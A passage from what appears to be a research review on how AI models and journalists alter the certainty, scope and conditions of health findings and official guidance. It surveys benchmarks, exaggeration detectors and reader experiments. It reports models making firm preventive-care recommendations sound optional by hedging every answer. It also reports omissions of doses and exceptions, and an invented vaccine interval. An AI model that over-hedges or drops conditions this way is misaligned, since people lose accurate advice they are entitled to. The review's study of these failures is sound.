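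He is right about that limit, which Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge. His complaint that abstracts are an unusually strict standard is less persuasive. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 100 full-length articles with the models' summaries of them, and the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the summaries. The cautious wording of abstracts therefore can't fully explain the models' overgeneralization.

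Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He calls this test anecdotal. It used only one paper, which was itself about overgeneralization, so it can't show whether newer models have improved.

Peters and Chin-Yee answer the main objection by arguing that when someone asks only for a summary of a text, the summary should keep the text's scope. The researchers who wrote the text may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it, and a reader of the summary has no way of knowing that.

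Much of this disagreement depends on what the user asked for. Peters and Chin-Yee's reply holds when the user writes "Summarize this guideline," which is a request for WHO's position, including its limits. Grawitch's objection holds when the user asks "Should I use sweeteners?" That is a request for advice, and a good answer might draw on other sources and skip whatever doesn't apply to the person asking.

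The reply is also stronger for official advice than for research papers. A guideline panel has already decided how far its advice should extend, after reviewing evidence the model may never have retrieved. A summary that extends the advice attributes to the panel a recommendation it didn't make. If there are good reasons to go further, the model can give them in a separate sentence.

### Hedge lists and trained scorers

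Researchers who use the source as their standard still need a way to detect changes in certainty. The simplest method is to have a program count words from a list of hedges, such as "may", "might" and "suggests", in both texts. A lower count in the rewrite is a sign that hedges were lost.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, tested how well hedge counts match the certainty people perceive. The correlation was 0.55, so the number of hedges accounted for only about 30% of the variation in people's ratings (0.55² ≈ 0.30). When they used the frequency of each hedge word to predict the ratings of new sentences, the predictions had almost no correlation with the actual ratings (−0.02), largely because so few sentences contained a hedge.

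Counting hedge words from a list misses doubt expressed in other ways. Pei and Jurgens give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which contains no hedges. "Suggests" also counts the same whether it marks a conditional recommendation or a low-certainty finding, and the count doesn't change when a "may" moves from one claim to another.

Pei and Jurgens had people rate about 1,550 research findings from abstracts and news stories on a six-point scale of certainty, then trained SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, and 0.57 on a random sample of findings.

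They also trained scorers for six aspects of a finding, including its numbers, its probability and any condition it depends on. The condition scorer was weak because the training data contained few uncertain conditions. Even a good one would not catch a dropped exception, because it rates how certain a condition sounds in a single text. If a rewrite of the sweetener guideline left out the exception for people with diabetes, the remaining sentence could score the same as before.

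Pei and Jurgens scored the certainty of 6,586 findings in both abstracts and news stories, and the news versions were less certain on average. Critics of science journalism would expect the opposite. However, the method may have missed some exaggeration because it matched findings by shared words, which probably excluded heavily reworded claims.

Trained scorers can also be poor at detecting added certainty. Belem and colleagues had models edit research findings to sound more or less certain, then scored the results with Pei and Jurgens' aspect scorers. Two of the scorers, for framing and probability, clearly detected the weakened versions, but their median change for the strengthened ones was about zero. In one sentence, "suggested" became "strongly support" and the score rose only from 0.997 to 0.999, because the original was already near the top of the scale. For their news comparison,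 Pei and Jurgens used a different scorer that rates whole sentences, and it may not have the same flaw.

### Comparing two texts

Exaggeration detection compares two texts about the same finding. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, built a test from the Cardiff group's data. They paired the main conclusion of each abstract with the matching sentence in its press release and placed both on a four-step scale: no relationship, correlation, conditional causation ("might cause") and causation. A release exaggerates if its sentence ranks higher than the abstract's.

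The release exaggerated the finding in 144 of the 663 pairs, played it down in 113 and matched it in 406. The Cardiff group's headline figures counted only exaggeration, so they did not show that understatement was nearly as common by this measure.

The best detection system rated the strength of each sentence separately and then compared the ratings. It scored 61 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Systems that judged exaggeration directly from the pair of sentences, with much less training data, reached only 47. Detection was hardest when one text made a direct causal claim and the other a conditional one, as happens when someone adds or removes a "may". The method covers only the causal strength of the main finding, so it misses changes to conditions, effect sizes and secondary claims.

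Wright and Augenstein already knew which sentences to compare, but in a long news story, a program first has to find the sentence that reports a given finding. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) assembled 6,000 pairs of sentences from papers, news stories and tweets for this purpose in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*. People rated 3,600 of the pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same), and software labeled the clearest cases.

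The ratings measure how much information two sentences share, but not which one makes the stronger claim. One of the paper's examples starts with a finding that higher magnesium intake "is associated with" a lower risk of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. In a news story this became a suggestion that magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits", and in a tweet it became "#Magnesium saves lives". Both rewrites are vaguer than the original finding, but only the news story is cautious.

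Wright and colleagues then used their matching system and the earlier certainty and exaggeration scorers on 1.1 million matched pairs from papers and news. Journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts, as Pei and Jurgens had found, but to overstate findings from the papers' limitations sections. "Compared with the source" is therefore ambiguous when the source is a long document. A news sentence could be weaker than the abstract but stronger than the limitations section, and a summary could match WHO's one-line recommendation but contradict the remarks below it.

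### Separate labels for separate changes

A single score can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* therefore labels causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately. In one of its examples, a study reported a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The public version warned that parents who talk to their kids about weight "could" cause eating disorders. That claim is broader and more causal than the study's but less certain, so a certainty score alone might class it as cautious.

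The study rated certainty on a four-level scale and found that it changed in 60% of 800 pairs. About 33% of the reports were more certain than the paper, which leaves about 27% that were less certain. But most changes were to a neighboring level, such as from "somewhat certain" to "certain". When the researchers merged the two middle levels into their neighbors, only 15% of the certain findings became uncertain and 13% of the uncertain ones became certain. Because most findings were certain to begin with, more findings lost certainty than gained it on this two-level scale, the reverse of the four-level result.

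Some of the 60% is probably noise. People rated each finding separately and often disagreed about the same sentence, so a paper and an equally certain news report could easily receive different labels. The researchers combined several people's ratings to limit the noise, but that can't remove it entirely.

In the newest method, a model compares the certainty of two texts side by side. Belem and colleagues used this method and checked it against human ratings. They found that the side-by-side comparison was essential, because a model asked to score each text separately often gave identical scores to sentences that differed by a "potentially" or a "strongly".

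Comparing the original and the paraphrase side by side reveals smaller changes. A radiologist wrote that the outline of a patient's heart "appears top normal in size", and a model simplified this to "The heart is a normal size." A trained scorer detected no change, but the pairwise judge found a clear increase in certainty.

The judge was also sometimes too sensitive, treating "may serve" and "could function as" as different levels of certainty. Comparing two versions of a claim also can't detect claims that the rewrite left out, or show whether the source was right.

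### How well people agree

Researchers check all these tools against human judgment, but people often disagree about how certain a statement is. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha (α) or Cohen's kappa (κ). The two are not strictly comparable, but on both, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
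| Peters and Chin-Yee | Whether a text's conclusions were generalized | κ = 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Pei and Jurgens | How certain a finding sounds | α = 0.67 |
| Wright and colleagues | How far two sentences give the same information | α = 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Belem and colleagues | Which of two texts sounds more certain | α ≈ 0.25 |
| *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* | How certain a finding sounds | κ = 0.20 |

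Training accounts for some of the differences. Pei and Jurgens gave their raters an hour of instruction, kept those who did well, and held practice rounds with discussion. The raters in the last study had degrees in relevant fields but worked online. Wright and colleagues' figure is inflated because they removed the least reliable raters' labels and replaced outlying ratings with their own.

Peters and Chin-Yee's coders agreed most because they looked for features such as tense, which are easier to identify than a degree of confidence. Their counts are therefore reproducible, but that doesn't mean a change of tense matters more to a reader than a missing "may".

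People agree much more when a change is large. Three members of Belem and colleagues' team labeled 150 of the edited pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters), was about 0.74 for pairs that models had deliberately made more or less certain, but only 0.22 for pairs meant to be equally certain. Counts of clear shifts are therefore more trustworthy than counts of every shift. Averages over hundreds of pairs can still reveal a tendency when individual ratings are noisy, but a small shift in one sentence is weak evidence that the rewrite is distorted.

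### One rewrite, several verdicts

Suppose that a model drafts a leaflet from a guideline with 20 hedged claims. It keeps 12 unchanged, strengthens 5, weakens 1 and omits 2. Three reasonable measures give these results:

- Distortion among retained claims: (5 + 1) ÷ 18 = 33%
- Inflation ratio: 5 strengthened to 1 weakened, or 5 to 1
- Total loss, counting every claim that the leaflet changed or omitted: (5 + 1 + 2) ÷ 20 = 40%

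By the first measure, two-thirds of the surviving claims are intact, which sounds tolerable for a draft. The second measure suggests a strong bias toward overstatement, but it depends heavily on there being only one weakened claim. With two, the ratio would have halved to 2.5 to 1. Only the third measure includes the omissions.

The choice matters more when an agency compares drafts. Here is the same leaflet, A, beside two others:

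| Leaflet | Unchanged | Strengthened | Weakened | Omitted | Distortion among retained claims | Inflation ratio | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 5 to 1 | 40% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 17% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| C | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 60% | 1 to 1 | 60% |

Leaflet B has the lowest distortion because it omits 8 claims that it might otherwise have changed. Leaflet C has a perfectly balanced ratio, although it changes more than half of the claims. Leaflet A has the worst ratio but keeps the most claims intact.

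All three measures treat the guideline as correct. If the guideline over-hedged 2 of the 5 claims that leaflet A strengthened but worded the rest correctly, and A's wording of those 2 fits the evidence, then only 4 of the 18 retained claims are wrong (22%). The measures also give every claim the same weight. If one of the two claims A omitted was the exception for people with diabetes, a reader with diabetes would be better off with a leaflet that kept the exception, even if it changed "may" to "probably" six times.

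## Whether official advice suffers the same losses as research findings

Official advice depends on details that research abstracts seldom contain, such as who is eligible or exempt, what dose to take, when to start and stop, and whether the wording is "should" or "consider". Studies of abstracts therefore can't show how often a model would lose these details.

Four studies come closer to answering this question, and their results don't all match those for abstracts. When models answered from memory, they often made firm recommendations sound optional. When GPT-4 rewrote medicines guidelines, pharmacists noticed missing details more often than changed meanings. The study of hospital notes was the only one in which models mostly turned hedged statements into definite ones. None of the four measured whether a model's paraphrase of a graded public health recommendation was as strong as the original,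 so they can't show how often "consider" becomes "should".

### A test built from UK guidance

Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, tested 24 models on UK government guidance about subjects from vaccines to toxic chemicals. The team works at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), and it built the test, called PubHealthBench, in four steps:

1. The researchers collected 1,150 current guidance documents and split them into 20,488 sections.
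2. A model picked out the sections that contained a recommendation. After the team removed very long ones, 7,946 were left.
3. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two questions about each section, each with one correct answer and six plausible wrong ones.
4. Another model flagged faulty questions. The team removed those, along with questions on withdrawn guidance, and evened out the mix of web pages and PDFs. That left 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

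Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and estimated that about 5.5% of the full set were ambiguous or invalid. Most of these had two defensible answers, so a perfectly informed model would score about 97%.

The models had no web search. They answered the multiple-choice questions, then answered 760 of the reviewed questions in their own words, without seeing the options. GPT-4o mini compared each free-text answer with the original section and five related sections, with instructions to fail any answer that left out a key detail or added one that wasn't in the guidance.

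These are the scores of six of the models on the reviewed questions:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text | Free text, guidance for the public | Free text, guidance for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% | 86% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% | 82% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% | 77% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% | 38% | 16% |

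Non-experts with a search engine and about two minutes per question scored 88% on the multiple-choice questions, and the best models scored higher. The non-experts didn't take the free-text test, so it isn't clear whether they would have scored above 74% on it.

Every model did worse in free text than on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice question lists the right dose or waiting time, so the model only has to recognize it, whereas a chatbot has to produce it. The pass mark was also strict. The judge was over 99% accurate on test answers made by inserting known right or wrong options into templates, but real answers are messier. Three other judge models agreed with it fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 across the four), but individual grades are still open to dispute.

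Models did best on guidance written for the public, which is encouraging because the public is least able to spot a mistake. But o1 still got about one in seven of those questions wrong.

### Whether the errors were lost conditions

Some of the failed answers probably dropped a hedge or qualifier, but Harris and colleagues didn't count these separately. They had a model sort the failed answers into those that added something, those that omitted a required point and those that contradicted the guidance. Omissions and contradictions were the main problems. An omitted point could be a condition, but it could equally be a step in a procedure.

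The team also read a sample of o1's contradictions and found that most involved acting too early or too late, or doing something that the guidance didn't recommend. Three of their examples show how different these errors can be:

| Question | UKHSA guidance | o1's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When to give the MenACWY meningitis vaccine to someone who had the MenC vaccine at age 10 or over | At the recommended age, after any interval | Ordinarily at least 12 months later |
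| How long to watch for new cases after a scabies outbreak in a care home | 12 weeks from the start of symptoms in the last known case | Four weeks after everyone has finished treatment |
| What to do if a flu patient's virus may be resistant to the drug zanamivir | Continue the drug and arrange urgent resistance testing | Stop the drug, switch to another and send a sample for testing |

In the vaccine example, o1 invented a condition instead of dropping one. A teenager who followed its answer might wait months for protection that was available immediately. Counting deleted qualifiers would miss this error, and so would measuring certainty, because "at least 12 months" sounds just as confident as "any interval".

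PubHealthBench can't show whether a model would mention an exception unprompted, because the model that wrote its questions was told to include all relevant context, such as the disease and the group of people concerned. A question about WHO's sweetener guideline, for example, would state that the user had diabetes, which makes it an easier test than one where the model has to bring up diabetes itself.

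The benchmark also tests memory, not paraphrasing. In a blog post, Harris, the lead author, gives three reasons why guidance may be hard for models to remember accurately. Agencies revise it often, and 31% of the source material had changed at least partly in 2024. Health bodies in different countries publish slightly different advice on the same topic, so a model may give a British user the American version. Some recommendations cover situations so rare that few web pages discuss them. A chatbot that opened the current UKHSA page would avoid many errors of memory, though it could make new errors when summarizing the page.

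Official wording may be easier for models to handle than scientific prose. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) tested whether seven models could judge 9,088 public health claims as true or false. The models were more accurate on claims from the CDC's website than on claims from abstracts on *Nature*'s website. After an informal look at the mistakes, Garg and Fetzer thought the models had the most trouble with long, hedged sentences that contained several findings, and less trouble with short sentences that began with something like "The CDC says".

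That comparison is only suggestive, however, because Garg and Fetzer left out every claim labeled "unproven" or a "mixture" of true and false, where hedges matter most. Guidance also stops being short and simple once its writers add exceptions.

### Firm recommendations made to sound optional

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, found that models often turned firm official recommendations into cautious ones, whereas they exaggerate research abstracts. They compared models' advice with all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had on its website in May 2025, which cover screening, counseling and preventive medicines.

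For each recommendation, a model wrote a question from someone the recommendation covered, such as a 70-year-old man who had smoked asking about screening for an abdominal aortic aneurysm. Johnson and Gaissmaier put the questions to 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three models in both rounds. GPT-4.1 mini then judged twice whether each answer matched the Task Force's position, and the main results include only cases where the two judgments agreed.

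| Grade | Task Force's position | Recommendations | Answers that matched, 2025 | Answers that matched, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends, with high certainty of substantial benefit | 14 | 85% | 93% |
| B | Recommends, with less certainty or a smaller benefit | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| C | Offer selectively, depending on clinician's judgment and patient's wishes | 8 | 92% | 95% |
| D | Recommends against | 22 | 62% | 83% |
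| I | Evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits and harms | 58 | 28% | 41% |

Overall, 55% of answers matched in 2025 and 68% in 2026. The three models tested in both rounds scored about the same each time, so the gain came from newer models. The best of these, Claude Opus 4.8, matched 88% of the time.

Models did best on grade C, even though it is the most nuanced recommendation. Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute this to the models' tendency to answer every question as if it were a C, by listing considerations and leaving the decision to the user and a doctor. This approach suits a grade C recommendation but makes an A or B sound weaker than it is.

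In one example, a simulated pregnant user asked whether to have counseling to support breastfeeding, which the Task Force recommends with a B grade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the likely benefits, then called the decision "personal" and said it might depend on her goals, her experience and how much time she had. GPT-4.1 mini classified this answer as a match when the only options were match and no match, but as equivocal when it had four categories. The match rates therefore include answers that supported the recommended service, but less firmly than the Task Force did.

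Using the four categories, GPT-4.1 mini classed 98% of the answers in 2025 and 85% in 2026 as equivocating or as encouraging the user to seek more information. Those figures exaggerate the problem, because this category could include a clear "yes" followed by a suggestion to see a doctor, which many people would think sensible. The prompt also encouraged caution by stating twice that the user wanted only non-binding, hypothetical advice. When Johnson and Gaissmaier removed that wording in 2026, the share fell from 85% to 51%, although the best match rate stayed at 88%.

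This is the strongest evidence that models over-hedge official advice, and it supports the concern that vague answers give readers an excuse to delay. It is compatible with the findings on abstracts, because summarizing a paper means reporting someone else's result, while answering "Should I be screened?" means advising a stranger, and developers have reasons to make models cautious when they do that.

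### Recommendations without enough evidence

Models did worst on "I" statements, which the Task Force issues when it finds too little evidence to recommend for or against something. These statements make up 41% of the set, so they lower the overall scores. Weighted by the number of recommendations in each grade, the 2026 match rate averages about 86% for grades A to D, compared with 41% for I statements.

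Cautious wording alone doesn't convey an I statement. "Talk to your doctor about whether this is right for you" implies that a doctor could work out the answer, but the Task Force's position is that the research doesn't yet provide one. A reader who hears only the advice to ask a doctor may expect a benefit that nobody has established.

Johnson and Gaissmaier also asked the models to grade each activity on the Task Force's scale. The best model matched 86% of the official grades in 2025, and two models matched 94% in 2026. The ordinary advice of one of those two, GPT-5.5, matched only 81% of the time, so some models could identify the grade better than their advice suggested. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the match rate of GPT-5.5's advice to 96%.

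The grading errors were concentrated in the I statements. Grades A to D all require at least moderate certainty, so a model that gave one of them to an I topic overstated the evidence. Models can therefore hedge firm recommendations too much and still make weak evidence sound more certain than it is. Belem and colleagues found a similar pattern when models paraphrased the most and least certain research findings.

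Of the four studies, this grading exercise comes closest to scoring recommendation strength directly. But the models had no text to restate, so it tested what they knew or could work out, not whether they would preserve a recommendation's strength when paraphrasing it. Researchers could test that by having a model paraphrase a graded recommendation for the public, then asking readers who had seen only the paraphrase to guess the grade.

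Johnson and Gaissmaier didn't test exceptions either. Every simulated user belonged to the group that the recommendation covered, so no model could give advice to someone it wasn't meant for. GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts are also less certain than they look, because its high agreement with itself doesn't show that they were correct.

### Guidelines with details missing

In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite the official text of 20 entries from the Injectable Medicines Guide, an online National Health Service (NHS) reference that nurses use to prepare and give injections. They prompted the model to make the text clearer without changing the content.

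Three intensive care pharmacists compared the versions and found the rewritten guideline easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings, preferred the original in 11, and saw no difference in 23. Readability improved by about a third of a school year on one formula and did not improve on another.

The pharmacists also looked for clinically relevant changes in each of the 153 subsections:

| Problem | Flagged by at least one pharmacist | Flagged by all three |
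|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30 (20%) | 8 |
| Change in meaning | 18 (12%) | 0 |
| Addition | 7 (5%) | 0 |

Omissions were the most common problem and the only kind that all three pharmacists ever flagged in the same subsection. Some rewrites omitted everything in a subsection, such as the advice on extravasation (when a drug leaks out of the vein into surrounding tissue) or on compatibility. Others omitted one detail, such as the information about one of several doses. A nurse giving that dose would miss the information that applies to it, just as a reader with diabetes would miss WHO's exception if a paraphrase left it out.

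The researchers caused some of the omissions by telling GPT-4 to remove information about the size of infusion bags, because they had misread an earlier recommendation. Six of the 12 comments about omissions from the dilution instructions concerned the missing bag volume. The researchers' mistake doesn't explain the loss of doses or whole subsections.

Two of the changes in meaning were plain errors: "hypotension" (low blood pressure) became "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and "mg/mL" was shortened to "mg". Others were closer to inflating or reducing certainty. One rewrite made a side effect sound probable when the original called it possible, and another weakened a safety warning. Only one pharmacist noticed most of the changes in meaning, which fits the weak agreement about small shifts in other studies.

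An automatic check would have passed most of these rewrites. Jones and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how similar each rewrite was to its original. All 20 scored between 0.88 and 0.96. A rewrite of a long guideline can leave out a dose and still closely resemble the original.

Nelson and Wright (2026) argue in *Beyond GPT-4* that the study describes a single pass by one old model, GPT-4, which dates from March 2023. In newer systems, one model can edit while another checks the draft for omissions, and ordinary software can confirm that every drug name and unit is still there. They are right that the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to current models. But they also point out that the guide was a relatively easy case, because it gives step-by-step instructions with clear right answers. Writing guidelines on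 managing a disease requires weighing conflicting evidence and relying partly on expert judgment.

Public health advice is more like those guidelines. The injectable medicines guide is also written for professionals and consists mostly of instructions, so the study provides little evidence about "should" and "consider". Jones and colleagues compared the readability of GPT-4's versions with that of human editors' revisions, but they didn't compare the number of omissions, so it isn't known whether the editors lost fewer details.

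### Hospital notes rewritten for patients

The nearest large test of rewriting for lay readers used medical records. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, took 1,200 documents from hospital discharge summaries, scan reports and pathology reports. In them, a program found 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and a phrase that showed how sure the writer was, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". It sorted the phrases into five levels:

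- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probable ("likely")
- possible ("may represent")
- undetermined ("unclear")
- only something to check for ("rule out")

Three models then rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. With an ordinary prompt, these were the results:

| Model | Findings still in the rewrite | Of those, same level of certainty | Made definite | Made more doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
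| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 34% | 45% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 39% | 43% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 38% | 43% | 2% |

The models kept fewer than half of the findings when rewriting, and well under half of those kept their original level of certainty. About two in five lost the qualifying phrase, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Only 11% to 18% of the original pairs of finding and certainty level were preserved (the product of the first two columns). The models did somewhat better when they summarized the documents for other clinicians, preserving the level of certainty in 43% to 46% of the findings they kept. An instruction to preserve hedges helped with both tasks, but many errors remained.

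These rates are much higher than Belem and colleagues found when models simplified single sentences from X-ray reports. Whole documents give a model more to cut, and Belem and colleagues' prompt was stricter about keeping clinical details. The studies also used different measures. Du and colleagues searched for 91 listed phrases, and two reviewers judged 82% of a sample of the pairs correct. If a rewrite replaced "indeterminate" with "your doctors can't tell yet", this kind of search might count the hedge as lost even though a patient would still see the uncertainty.

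Some of the omissions are also harmless. A patient doesn't need every normal result, and "your lungs are clear" is a good replacement for "no pneumonia" even though the program can't find the word "pneumonia" in it. About a third of the 9,184 phrases are negations like "no pneumonia", not hedges, and the rates in the table combine the two.

Models made findings definite more than 20 times as often as they made them more doubtful, but this ratio also calls for caution because the set contains only findings that already had a qualifying phrase. If a model changed an unqualified diagnosis of pneumonia to "possible pneumonia", that change wouldn't appear in the results. Johnson and Gaissmaier found over-hedging partly because they included firm recommendations that a model could weaken.

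### Why patient notes differ from public advice

"Possible pneumonia" in a hospital note describes what a doctor knew about one patient at the time. Colleagues who read it know that the patient needs another scan, which may settle the matter within hours. In public health advice, "may reduce the risk" describes the average effect of an action on a large group. No test on an individual reader can settle that, and the hedge may stay accurate for years until someone runs a better trial.

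Clinical notes also contain few of the qualifiers that make advice conditional, because each note concerns a single patient and the writer doesn't need to specify who is eligible or exempt. A model could keep every "possible" and "probable" in a discharge summary and still often drop the age limits from a vaccination leaflet.

Doctors' notes are also terser than guidelines, which spell out their cautions and often repeat them. Doctors sometimes mark a suspected diagnosis with only a question mark, which a model can easily lose when it writes full sentences. Du and colleagues also favored documents with a wide range of certainty levels, so their notes probably contain more hedges than usual. The rate at which models turned hedged findings into definite ones is therefore probably a poor estimate for official advice, though it does show that asking for patient-friendly language doesn't make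 a model keep hedges.

A faulty search summary of vaccination advice can reach thousands of people who may have no one to correct the mistake, whereas someone who misreads a discharge summary usually has a doctor who knows the case and can correct them.

### Liver test ranges without their conditions

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have omitted conditions in real use. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported in January that some Overviews were putting people at risk. Several of its examples were wrong, but one mainly lacked context. People who searched for the normal range for liver blood tests got "masses of numbers, little context", in the Guardian's words as quoted by Gizmodo. The summary did not account for sex, ethnicity or nationality, and Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical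 advice* (2026) also mentions age.

Like a recommendation with a condition attached, a range of normal results applies only to some people. Someone who compared a result with the wrong range might mistake a warning sign for a normal result and skip a follow-up appointment. The summary could mislead that reader even if every number in it were right for somebody.

Google disputed the investigation's conclusions, according to Search Engine Journal. It replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", and that from what it could assess, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. Google also said that most Overviews were "factual and helpful" and that it acts when they miss context. However, readers who see a suggestion to consult an expert, like those who see a disclaimer, don't learn from it that the range may not apply to them.

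*Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that Google had removed some of the health summaries by January 12. Gizmodo searched for the normal range of "liver blood tests" and of "liver function tests" and found that neither search produced an Overview any longer. Android Authority noted that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded searches could still produce one.

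These cases show that the problem occurs in a widely used product, but not how often. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that outsiders can't find out, because harm from AI health guidance leaves no record outside the company's platform and users have no channel for reporting it.

Legal and political pressure has grown since January. In June, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Because the ruling concerned false answers, it may not cover a summary that gives numbers correct for some people and omits only the conditions attached to them.

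In November, Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and other charities in an open letter to the UK's minister for AI. They asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information, answers based on trusted UK sources, and monitoring of the effects on patient safety. Trusted sources would prevent some errors, but GPT-4 dropped doses even when working from the NHS guide, so a standard would also have to cover what a summary leaves out.

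## Whether readers notice a missing hedge

People who read in a chatbot's answer that sweeteners "raise the risk of diabetes" can't tell from that wording that the guideline was more cautious. Researchers therefore test the effect of hedges indirectly, by showing people different versions of a claim and comparing their reactions.

A lost hedge could change how certain or broad a claim seems to readers, make them believe it more, or change how they act on it. One effect doesn't guarantee the next, since someone can notice the "may" in a claim about a drug and take the drug anyway. Most experiments have measured impressions and beliefs, some have measured intentions, and very few have measured anything close to behavior.

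### How readers rank causal wording

Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused another. Readers sorted the wording into three groups:

- direct statements, such as "makes" or "increases", which they took as the most causal
- "can" statements, such as "can increase"
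- weaker statements, such as "might cause", "linked" and "associated with"

Readers didn't consistently separate the phrases within the weakest group, but the Cardiff group's scale for press releases ranks "might raise" above "associated with". Fradera (2017) reports that when the researchers rechecked their 2014 data using the distinctions readers make, only a fifth of articles contained an exaggeration.

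Some of the changes that researchers count in AI summaries may therefore make little difference to the public. Changing "is linked to" to "might cause" is an error that an epidemiologist would object to, but most readers would take the two phrases in much the same way. Changing "might reduce" to "reduces" is more serious because it moves the claim from the weakest group to the strongest. Changing "might" to "can" looks harmless and is easy to overlook, but readers rank "can" as stronger.

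Readers sometimes miss even the difference between correlation and cause. In *Communicating research findings*, many participants saw no major difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects", and their answers also varied with their existing beliefs about the subject. The study used a convenience sample and covered only three topics.

Educated readers, at least, can notice a clearer contrast in wording. Silicon Canals describes an experiment with 1,105 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Some read a real abstract with its original causal wording, while others read a version that described only associations or one with an added note that the study couldn't establish cause. The changes shifted people's answers when the researchers asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence.

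### "Might" and "the study suggests"

For *Generics in science communication*, 432 people rated 18 findings from psychology and medicine. Each person saw six as bare generics ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), six in the past tense and six with a hedge. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

On a five-point scale, generics seemed to apply to more people than past-tense claims did (by 0.36 points) or hedged claims did (by 0.30). Credibility differed less, with hedged claims scoring 0.14 points below generics and past-tense claims 0.05 above them. These averages include the models' ratings as well as people's.

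Laypeople read generics about 0.3 points more broadly than psychologists and 0.5 points more broadly than biomedical researchers, and the models rated them more broadly still. For past-tense claims, the gap between laypeople and psychologists grew to about 0.8 points, because psychologists narrowed their reading much more than laypeople did. Keeping the past tense may therefore do less to stop the public from overgeneralizing than Peters and Chin-Yee's coding of summaries implies. Also, 179 of the 192 laypeople had a bachelor's degree, so they were not typical of the public.

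The ratings don't show which hedge lowered credibility, because the researchers grouped claims containing "might" with claims that began "the study suggests". They also asked which wording would best report a treatment's statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the 345 people who chose an option, 64% picked "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense, 12% chose "might" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic most often, in 52% of its answers, while DeepSeek mostly agreed with the human majority.

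People's comments explain the preference. "The study suggests" shows readers where a claim comes from, so they can ask how much weight one study deserves, whereas "might" lowers the certainty without giving a reason. One person objected that a claim with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". Some people also objected to "suggests", which they thought could imply a small effect or doubtful statistics.

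This complicates GRADE's standard wording, which uses "may" and "the evidence suggests" interchangeably to signal low certainty. If readers find one phrase informative and the other empty, a model that swaps them keeps the official meaning but could still change readers' impression. However, the survey asked about reporting a single study, and people's preferences as writers don't show how well they understand each phrase as readers.

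### Caveats register, even when they make no sense

Whole-sentence caveats are harder to miss than single words. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave people short news stories, some of which ended with a caveat. In the general version, the scientists wanted more research before generalizing their results. The specific version also included a reason, such as the simplicity of the task.

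Readers then rated how confident the researchers were, from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered the rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Neither made the stories less interesting or harder to understand, which, like the evidence on news coverage, undermines a common excuse for cutting caveats.

Bott and colleagues also tried caveats that made no sense. In a story about testosterone and empathy, they introduced an irrelevant fact about brain activity with the words "One caveat to the findings". Perceived confidence still fell by about 6 points, but it didn't fall when they introduced the same fact as an exciting development.

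So readers notice that a claim is limited even when they can't tell how. That may be enough for a general warning about weak evidence, but not for a condition such as WHO's exception for people with diabetes.

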